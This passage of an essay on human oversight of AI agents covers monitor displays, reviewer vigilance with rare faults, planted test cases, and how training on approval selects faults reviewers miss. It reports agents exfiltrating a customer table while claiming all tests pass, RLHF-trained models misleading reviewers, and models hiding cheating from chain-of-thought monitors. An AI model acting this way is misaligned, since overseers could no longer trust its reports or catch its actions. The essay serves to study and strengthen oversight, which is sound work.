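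Another display, Visual Patient, replaces numbers and curves with an animated body that breathes, pulses and changes colour when blood oxygen falls, and it can show 11 vital signs. *Comparing Classroom Instruction to Individual Instruction* reports that in earlier work by Tscholl and colleagues, anaesthesia staff recalled more vital signs after a brief look at Visual Patient than after a brief look at a conventional monitor. They also felt more confident and found the display less effort to read. Remembering more signs should help, but better recall does not show that staff treat patients better.

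An agent's run has no body to look at, and reviewers don't have a lifetime's experience of what a healthy run looks like, so the designer has to create a normal shape and make sure every departure from it means something. Joining eight unrelated measurements into an octagon wouldn't do this, because the shape would depend on the order in which the measurements were placed, and a dent might not mean anything.

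Designers have applied ecological interface design to many kinds of systems since 1992, according to McIlroy and Stanton (2015). But *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that many attempts to use the approach outside process control have raised usability concerns and led to misconceptions about it.

### What the reviewer of a flagged run sees

One example is the agent that copies, renames and uploads a customer table while rewriting a payment system. The monitor flags the upload. The agent writes in its final message that the new system works and all the tests pass.

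At the top of the reviewer's screen are the user's instruction, the flagged action and its result, copied word for word. Below them is a row for each limit:

| Limit | What the company measures, and where | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the payment system | Files and tables created or changed elsewhere (file system, database) | 0 | 1 |
| Send no customer data outside the company | Megabytes sent to unapproved addresses (network) | 0 | 310 |
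| Gain no new access | Permissions the agent has now but lacked at the start (access system) | 0 | 0 |
| Get approval before each release | Releases without a matching approval (release system) | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the existing tests alone | Tests deleted or changed (code repository) | 0 | 0 |

The **limits** come from the user's instruction and the company's rules. Someone with authority over the payment system should approve the list of limits before the run, because a reviewer who sets them afterward may choose ones that fit her first impression. An AI model can draft the list, as long as it isn't the agent under review.

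If an agent copies a customer file, renames the copy and uploads it to an unapproved address, a count of uploaded files with "customer" in their names will stay at zero, but the amount of data sent to unapproved addresses will rise. The measurement also has to come from a source the agent can't alter, because even an honest agent can be wrong about what it did.

The fourth row turns a missing approval, which people easily overlook, into a number on the screen.

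**Position.** Each row has a dot on a short horizontal scale, with the expected value at the same place in every row. When the agent has respected all the limits, the five dots form a straight column, which is a simple emergent feature. A dot to the right of the column marks a broken limit. People read position more accurately than shade or area. The scales have different units, so distances can't be compared between rows, and the exact figure is shown next to each dot.

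If the display shows both the expected and actual values, the reviewer doesn't have to remember what the agent was allowed to do. When a measurement has no sharp limit, such as the number of files changed in a large rewrite, the display can show a grey band covering the values seen in most past runs of a similar kind.

The band's width involves the same trade-off as a monitor's criterion, since a narrow band causes false alarms and a wide one can hide a small theft. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge this difficulty in plants, where sensors are noisy and the model of normal behaviour is never exact.

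The display's one striking feature is the colour red, which appears only when the agent has broken a limit in a way that nobody can undo. Here the upload is red. The copied table is out of line but stays black, because the company can delete it. If every odd measurement were red, the upload would no longer stand out. The red dot also has a different shape, for reviewers who can't distinguish the colours.

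In AlertWatch, a display for anaesthetists, organs turn green, yellow or red according to their present state, while an orange outline marks a risk the patient already had (Tremper, Mace and colleagues, 2018, *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care*). A company could use the same distinction to monitor AI agents. An agent's standing permission to read customer data is an existing risk, so it should get an unobtrusive outline, with red reserved for when something happens. Tremper and colleagues describe the design but don't test it, and some of them work for the company that sells it.

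**Raw evidence.** Selecting the red dot opens the network record of the upload and lists every earlier action on the same data. The copying (action 40), renaming (action 190) and uploading (action 370) now appear one below the other. The reviewer can open the full log at any of these lines to see what happened before and after.

The agent's own account comes last. Each claim has a link to the supporting record, or a note that the company has none. The screen doesn't show an AI verdict until the reviewer has given hers, because seeing the AI's verdicts led raters in a study by Jain and colleagues to repeat its mistakes.

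She still has to decide what the broken limit means. The unapproved address might belong to a new payment provider that the user mentioned in the instruction, in which case the list of approved addresses is out of date. Because the display makes the upload easy to find, she can spend her three minutes on that question.

### Tests with AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps people catch an agent's mistakes. Its three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

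In the first study, people used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of those users noticed. On another task, the log recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The user believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

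In the second study, people judged an agent's finished tasks using one of three summaries. The summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
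| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little else. They did best with the specification, which fits the advice to start from limits. But each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions could explain some of the gap. People also took longest with the specification, and some complained that it separated the facts from the account of what the agent had done.

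The third study put the specification and the full log on one screen, with links between them. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, and half the answers were wrong.

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 (73%) with the old one. The detailed results imply that this small gain came entirely from accepting more of the correct answers, because people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

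When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, though the study is small enough that the true difference in time could be zero. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This is a problem for a company because a confident reviewer is less likely to ask a colleague.

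The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the specification by hand, following the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. This is a good reason to fill in the display from independent records and to leave a limit unmarked when it holds. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test a version without ticks. They also note that many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

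*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on an easier task. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, such as which files they had produced and how long each part had taken. The AgentGUI interface visually separates reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows the run on a timeline. People took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One low score on the existing dashboard accounts for some of the accuracy gap.

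The participants knew what to look for, and they knew from the quiz where to find it. The study is therefore evidence that good layout helps people look things up, but it doesn't show whether they would notice misbehaviour that nobody had asked them about.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people who had experience of marking student work. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found frustrating and inefficient.

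All four groups designed their own interfaces with ways to filter or group the answers, so that reviewers could go to the important ones. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer because it led people to mark everything again. The company could also leave it out when reviewers browse a sample of ordinary runs, but would need to keep it for flagged runs, since somebody has to give a verdict on those.

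*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. Of the six changes the researchers made after two months, the tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other.

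The changes didn't settle what counted as a fault. One tutor realised they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody still has to decide what the assistant ought to do. A display of limits has the same weakness if nobody has agreed on the limits.

Very little direct evidence shows that perceptual design improves AI oversight. Of these four projects, only the Magentic-UI project measured whether people caught an agent's wrong answers, and in its controlled comparison the new display didn't help them catch more. The workshops and the tutor study recorded what reviewers wanted and how the work felt. None of the four tested an agent that was trying to hide something, or compared a plain log with a display built on independent measurements. Most of the evidence for such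 a display comes from control rooms, hospitals and laboratory experiments on vision.

### Faults that leave no trace

The main objection to this approach is that a display can reveal only faults that change something the company measures. An agent that gives a customer subtly bad advice may change no files, use no new permissions and send nothing to an unapproved address, so all its dots would stay in line. Vicente and Rasmussen accept a version of this objection, acknowledging that their method fails if designers don't know the constraints and that some important quantities have no sensor.

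A display that shows no fault could even make reviewers more likely to miss a harmful case. Suppose a day's 1,009 flags include 9 harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones, and the display shows a broken limit in 7 of the harmful cases and 100 of the harmless ones. Reviewers spend three minutes on each of these 107 cases and half a minute on each of the other 902. The work takes about 13 hours, compared with about 50 if every case got three minutes, but two harmful cases get only half a minute each, and the display shows nothing wrong with them.

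One reply is that limits cover more than a list of known faults does. An agent can leak a table by email, through a web form or inside an image, and a rule that data may go only to approved addresses covers all three. This reply is strong for data, money and access, where a company can write down what must not happen. Limits help little in judging whether advice is good or a design decision is sound.

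The company can also work out some things it doesn't measure directly. If the agent's log contains 400 actions but the servers carried out 412, 12 actions are missing from the log. The company doesn't know what they were, but it can show the gap as another dot out of line. Vicente and Rasmussen make a similar suggestion for industrial plants, where engineers can sometimes calculate a value that no instrument records.

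The display should also show what it leaves out. A limit with no measurement can have an empty grey row labelled "not measured", so that the reviewer doesn't take the missing measurement as a good sign. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the participant thought the other two summaries conveyed unfounded confidence.

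A grey row also shows the reviewer what to check herself. If nothing measures whether the agent's advice was sound, she can spend her half-minute reading the advice, and the company can allow more time for cases where its soundness is what matters. The company can also give some reviewers a random sample of the clean cases as plain logs, without the dots. If they find faults in those logs, the list of limits needs another row.

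## Keep reviewers alert when almost every case is harmless

Even with a clear display, reviewers will find nothing wrong with about 1,000 of the company's 1,009 daily flags. After a few dozen harmless cases, a reviewer may expect the next one to be harmless too. AISI lists the difficulty of staying attentive in these conditions as an open problem for people who audit AI systems.

Reviewers' attention can suffer in three ways. People miss more faults when faults are rare, even at the start of a shift. They tend to miss more as the shift goes on. They also check a system less once they trust it, even when they are rested. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't make faults less rare, so a company needs to know which of these problems it has.

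### Rare faults are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in professionals too.

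The prevalence effect seems to apply separately to each kind of target. In Airport Scanner, a phone game in which people look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These figures come from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which covers millions of searches and is described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the company's reviewers see a data leak every day and sabotage twice a year, they will probably be much worse at catching sabotage.

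*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, and this criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, which is the range the company's flags fall in.

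The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, presumably because this feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been no target. Reviewers of AI agents seldom get such feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them.

When harmful cases are rare, reviewers could miss them, but they could also start flagging harmless ones. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rare, people stretched it to include milder examples. A reviewer who hasn't seen a data theft for weeks might therefore start reporting untidy file names. Reviewing a transcript involves both searching for harm and deciding what counts as harm, so the company should check for both missed cases and a widening definition.

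### How much evidence a reviewer should demand

Some of this reluctance to raise a flag is rational. Suppose a reviewer's d′ is 2.5, about the same as a radiologist's when reading mammograms at her own pace. An ideal reviewer calls a case harmful only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful case as from a harmless one, where:

β = (harmless cases × cost of a false alarm) / (harmful cases × cost of a miss)

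If both mistakes cost the same, the company's 1,000 harmless flags and 9 harmful ones give a β of 111. With the harmless cases centred on zero and the harmful ones on 2.5, the best criterion is:

criterion = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ = 1.25 + 1.88 = 3.13

This is above the centre of the harmful cases, so the reviewer catches only 26% of them. If a second monitor first cuts the flags to 58, of which 8 are harmful, the same reviewer catches 70%. The table also shows the results if a miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

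| Flags the reviewer sees | Cost of a miss | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,009 (0.9% harmful) | Same as a false alarm | 2.4 of 9 (26%) | 1 of 1,000 |
| 58 (14% harmful) | Same as a false alarm | 5.6 of 8 (70%) | 1 of 50 |
| 1,009 (0.9% harmful) | 100 times as much | 8.0 of 9 (89%) | 98 of 1,000 |
| 58 (14% harmful) | 100 times as much | 7.9 of 8 (99%) | 22 of 50 |

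In monitoring, a false alarm and a missed harmful case are rarely equally bad. If they were, careful review would look almost pointless, because the reviewer in the first row makes about 7.5 mistakes a day and someone who approved everything without reading it would make 9. But looking again at a harmless case takes a colleague a few minutes, while missing a harmful one may mean a stolen customer table. The company should therefore want its reviewers to raise many more false alarms than they would if they were trying to be right as often as possible.

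Reviewers may have more reason to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing harm. If a reviewer stops a harmless run, an engineer complains the same afternoon, but perhaps nobody ever finds out if she passes a harmful one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. A company can also tell reviewers how many false alarms it will accept.

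The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and a reviewer who knows how rare harm is and has a d′ of 2.5 for both sets of flags. That d′ may be too high for the shorter list, because two monitors have already wrongly flagged its 50 harmless cases, which probably look more suspicious than most harmless cases.

### Send fewer flags, and read them twice

A second monitor improves the results whether or not misses are considered worse than false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad, the reviewer catches more than twice as many harmful cases, even though the second monitor wrongly discards one. If misses are worse, she catches about as many as before but raises 22 false alarms instead of 98. Her reading time also falls from 50 hours to 3, as long as the two monitors make different mistakes.

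A second reader is a more familiar remedy, but the evidence is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second reader reduced the effect and another in which it didn't. If two reviewers make independent mistakes and either can raise the alarm, the hit rate in the first row rises from 26% to 46%, but the review takes another 50 hours a day. For the 58 flags, the hit rate rises from 70% to 91% and the review takes 3 more hours. Real reviewers share some mistakes, so the gains would be smaller, but the shorter list is clearly the better place for a second reader.

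Changing the question reviewers answer can also help. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults. Participants missed far fewer rare targets when they picked the item most like a target than when they said whether a target was present. However, Becker and colleagues point out that a searcher using this method picks something in every bag, and that the low-prevalence effect returned when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked really was a target.

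A company could still use this for a first sort. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious of every ten flags and pass about 100 a day to a colleague. Up to 9% of the cases the colleague sees would then be harmful, instead of 0.9%. But if two harmful cases fell in the same ten, the reviewer could pass on only one. People may also find ten long transcripts harder to compare than ten letters on a screen.

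### Plant known faults among the real cases

Another way to make faults less rare is to add artificial ones. Many countries require airports to do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test.

Becker and colleagues tested planted cases on students searching for a T among Ls. In the first experiment, 102 people searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, with and without 50 extra displays that gave them feedback on their answers. The extra displays either came in one block, where half contained a T, or were scattered among the others, where all contained a T. Both arrangements raised the share of Ts that people found in the 250 real displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

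Planting one kind of fault did not help people find other kinds. In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people got better at finding that kind but not the other. A third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, may explain this. Planted cases made people look first at items resembling the target planted most often, but didn't make them inspect more items. The overall hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

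Planted data leaks probably won't help reviewers notice sabotage, so a company should plant many kinds of fault, including the rare ones it fears most. Even then, planted cases can't prepare reviewers for a fault that nobody has thought of.

To raise the share of flagged cases that are harmful from 0.9% to 10%, the company would need to plant about 102 harmful cases a day. Reviewing them would take about five hours, adding a tenth to the usual workload. If misses and false alarms were weighted equally, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who treated planted cases like real ones would then catch 64% of harmful cases instead of 26%, and raise about 17 false alarms a day instead of one. The students improved much less, though their targets were less rare to begin with.

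Somebody also has to make planted cases that look real. If reviewers can recognise them, they may become alert only to the planted cases. The system must also cancel any response to a planted case before a team acts on it, for example by shutting down servers to stop a fake theft.

The wider evidence is encouraging but mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies, including working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted cases may still be worth using where a second reader would cost more.

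### Be careful with feedback

Telling reviewers after every case whether they were right could make them miss more harmful cases, because they would nearly always be told that they had correctly passed a harmless one. The analysis by Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward saying "no" with such feedback than without it. Summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, but those estimates came from a single publication.

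Feedback on planted cases is different because it draws attention to faults, but Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to people expecting more targets, not to the feedback. A company can reasonably tell reviewers which planted faults they missed without congratulating them on every harmless case.

Some researchers have gone further and given people false feedback, such as telling them they missed targets that were never there. This can reduce the low-prevalence effect. But when people reading mammograms got exaggerated reports of their misses, they became too ready to report cancer. A company that lied to its reviewers about their performance would also risk losing their trust.

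*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although rarity influenced them more than reward did. By contrast, Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers filmed people as they searched, delayed their responses, or showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Making reviewers wait five seconds before they can approve a case is therefore unlikely to be enough.

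### Long shifts

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts Mackworth's 1948 finding that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it matters in jobs such as air-traffic control.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may demand more evidence before reporting one. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that the hit rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and that many standard tasks produce too few false alarms to reliably calculate d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline is a change in how much evidence people demand, driven by motivation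 and effort. If so, better instructions and incentives might help, in addition to rest.

The evidence applies best to people who watch something live, such as a dashboard of running agents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that quickly disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A flagged transcript also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. The company can make live monitoring more like transcript review by keeping each alert on the screen until somebody deals with it.

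Breaks and rotation are sensible, but how often people need them is hard to say. Airport screeners in the United States work at the X-ray machine for no more than 30 minutes at a time, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where that limit came from. If the company adopted it, 50 hours of daily review would take at least 100 sessions, and reviewers would sometimes have to hand over a half-read transcript. The company would do better to set its own limit by comparing the share of planted cases that reviewers catch early and late in a session.

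### Trust and approval fatigue

A well-rested reviewer can still pay too little attention because the system has always been right before. Researchers call this automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that users are in an awkward position because they want the agent to finish the job, but must also judge each step as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee any harm.

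If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 99 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. The share of dangerous requests that people approve is more informative. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, human testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether they were inattentive or didn't recognise the danger.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers time her can wait before clicking.

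Requesting approval less often addresses the cause more directly. The company can reserve approval for actions that need human judgement, and group related actions so that a reviewer sees a complete change instead of twenty separate requests. The drawbacks are that nobody approves the small actions in advance, and that reviewers may find a fault in a group only after the whole group is finished.

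### Why active reviewers still miss faults

People can also put effort into checking an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed the supplied checks, with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

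In one task, the program had to calculate what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They did something beyond the required check in 65 of them, so the failures were rarely due to simple inaction. The 43 unsuccessful attempts broke down as follows:

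| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

People's confidence gave little warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence hardly changed even after they saw the results of their first three tasks. Time was a better signal. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that counts a reviewer's clicks and tests could easily overrate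 reviewers who are busy but not careful.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It also seems to conflict with the 2013 study of airport screeners. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners in that study who had just seen a run of frequent threats remained better at spotting them after threats became rare again. Until someone resolves this, it seems safer to spread planted cases through a shift than to put them all at the start.

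People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but more of the checks in the second round were relevant, and people understood the results better. Seeing their earlier mistakes may have helped, although practice could also explain the improvement. Success rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

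These tasks were short and had planted defects. People missed most of the silent defects even though faults were common, with the agent's first attempt wrong two-thirds of the time. In the company's queue, fewer than one flag in a hundred is harmful, so rarity would be another problem.

### Make reviewers think before they see the answer

Most of the failed checks could not have exposed the defect. Before a reviewer opens the agent's account or an AI verdict, the company could ask her to write down what might be wrong and which check would reveal it. She would then give her own verdict before seeing the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording a first judgement so that the AI's answer doesn't anchor the reviewer's, and fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues give this some support.

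If writing down a first judgement takes an extra half-minute per case, it adds more than eight hours a day for 1,009 flags and about half an hour for 58. Some users also dislike tools that reduce their reliance on AI. Writing down a first judgement also does little to keep reviewers alert when harmful cases are rare, because a reviewer who expects every case to be harmless will write "harmless" first.

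She also needs enough skill to think of the right check. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace programming experience.

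Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasion when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents. Much of their evidence about agents comes from people's own reports, which is weaker evidence than measuring reviewers' skills over several years would be.

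They also argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving quickly, so reviewers may have little time to adapt. Neither point shows how fast skills will fade, but a company that waits for proof may have no staff left who can do the work unaided.

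The remedy is to have reviewers regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. One afternoon a week would take about a tenth of a full-time reviewer's hours. Someone who oversees coding agents might spend it fixing a real bug in the payment system, preferably in a part that the agents often change.

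## Guard against systems that learn what reviewers miss

Even alert, practised reviewers miss some kinds of fault more than others. If a developer trains an AI system on reviewers' approval, the training rewards outputs whose faults the reviewers miss. A growing share of the remaining faults are then ones people can't see, even if nobody intended this and the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

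A supplier may train its agent on users' ratings, or a company may train one on the runs that passed review. Even without training, a company can have a similar effect by trying several agents and keeping the one its reviewers flag least.

### How selection hides faults

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 pieces of code. Of these, 700 are sound, 200 have a fault that reviewers usually see, and 100 have a fault that they usually miss. Reviewers approve 95% of the sound pieces, 10% of those with visible faults and 90% of those with hidden ones. Each round of training then makes each type more or less common according to how often reviewers approved it:

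new share = old share × approval rate for that type / average approval rate

| Per 1,000 pieces of code | Sound | Visible fault | Hidden fault | Faults that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 700 | 200 | 100 | 190 of 300 (63%) |
| After one round | 858 | 26 | 116 | 35 of 142 (25%) |
| After five rounds | 902 | 0 | 98 | 10 of 98 (10%) |

The agent has improved and now produces two-thirds fewer faulty pieces. But reviewers catch 95% fewer, so their reports make the agent look much safer than it is. They are as careful as before, but they now catch 10% of the faulty pieces, down from 63%.

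The result is worse if faulty work looks better than sound work. Suppose reviewers approve only 85% of the sound pieces, perhaps because an honest agent mentions loose ends. Hidden faults then rise to 160 per 1,000 after five rounds and 309 after twenty, which is more than the total number of faults before training.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real reviewers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

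In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

The rewards in training came from automatic substitutes for human ratings. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

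People then judged outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions per task. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs' accuracy barely improved.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
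| Questions, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Reviewers' hit rate on the programs fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests. The incorrect programs now often passed every test a reviewer wrote, and were harder to read. On the questions, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and its invented evidence more believable.

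When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from what the training rewarded, rather than from training itself.

They also tried a probe on the model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this model the probe did little better than guessing. A company that tests its monitor only on deliberate sabotage may therefore learn little about how well the monitor catches faults that training has selected.

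### A challenge to the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that, in about 87% of cases, the software cut the passage too short for the model to work out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct. The training therefore couldn't teach the model to answer correctly and could only reward it for sounding right.

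Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on the questions with general preferences as the reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so it may depend on details of the setup.

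They tested only one of the three combinations and didn't repeat the experiment with human reviewers. For the programs, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text.

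The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But a reviewer who approves an agent's work from its summary is in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage. If her approval is then used to train the agent, the critique gives her company more reason to worry and suggests that the company should show her the evidence.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related effect in what models write. Training a model on human feedback led evaluators to give more than 80% of its responses the top rating. In marketplace tests, the same training produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

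### Penalising suspicious reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs. Developers may be tempted to use such a monitor in training too, penalising the model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat.

OpenAI tried this on coding tasks in its 2025 work on detecting misbehaviour in reasoning models. The penalty prevented some of the cheating, but the model continued much of it without stating its intention, so the monitor could no longer catch it. This is the same kind of selection as in the example with 1,000 pieces of code, because the penalty applies only to cheating that the model writes about.

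OpenAI has a policy against directly grading a model's chain of thought, but such a policy is difficult to keep. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that some of the models that scored OpenAI's training runs could see the reasoning of the model being trained, which OpenAI later discovered with an automated check. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which gave evidence that the mistake hadn't damaged monitorability. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once, though Anthropic's case for safety relies little on readable reasoning.

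Training can affect how a model thinks about oversight even if it never grades the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that as training to improve their abilities continued, o3 and some newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. The decline in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also seems to have happened without significant direct pressure. Keeping the monitor out of training therefore removes one cause of decline, but not all of them.

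### When the account is more persuasive than the evidence

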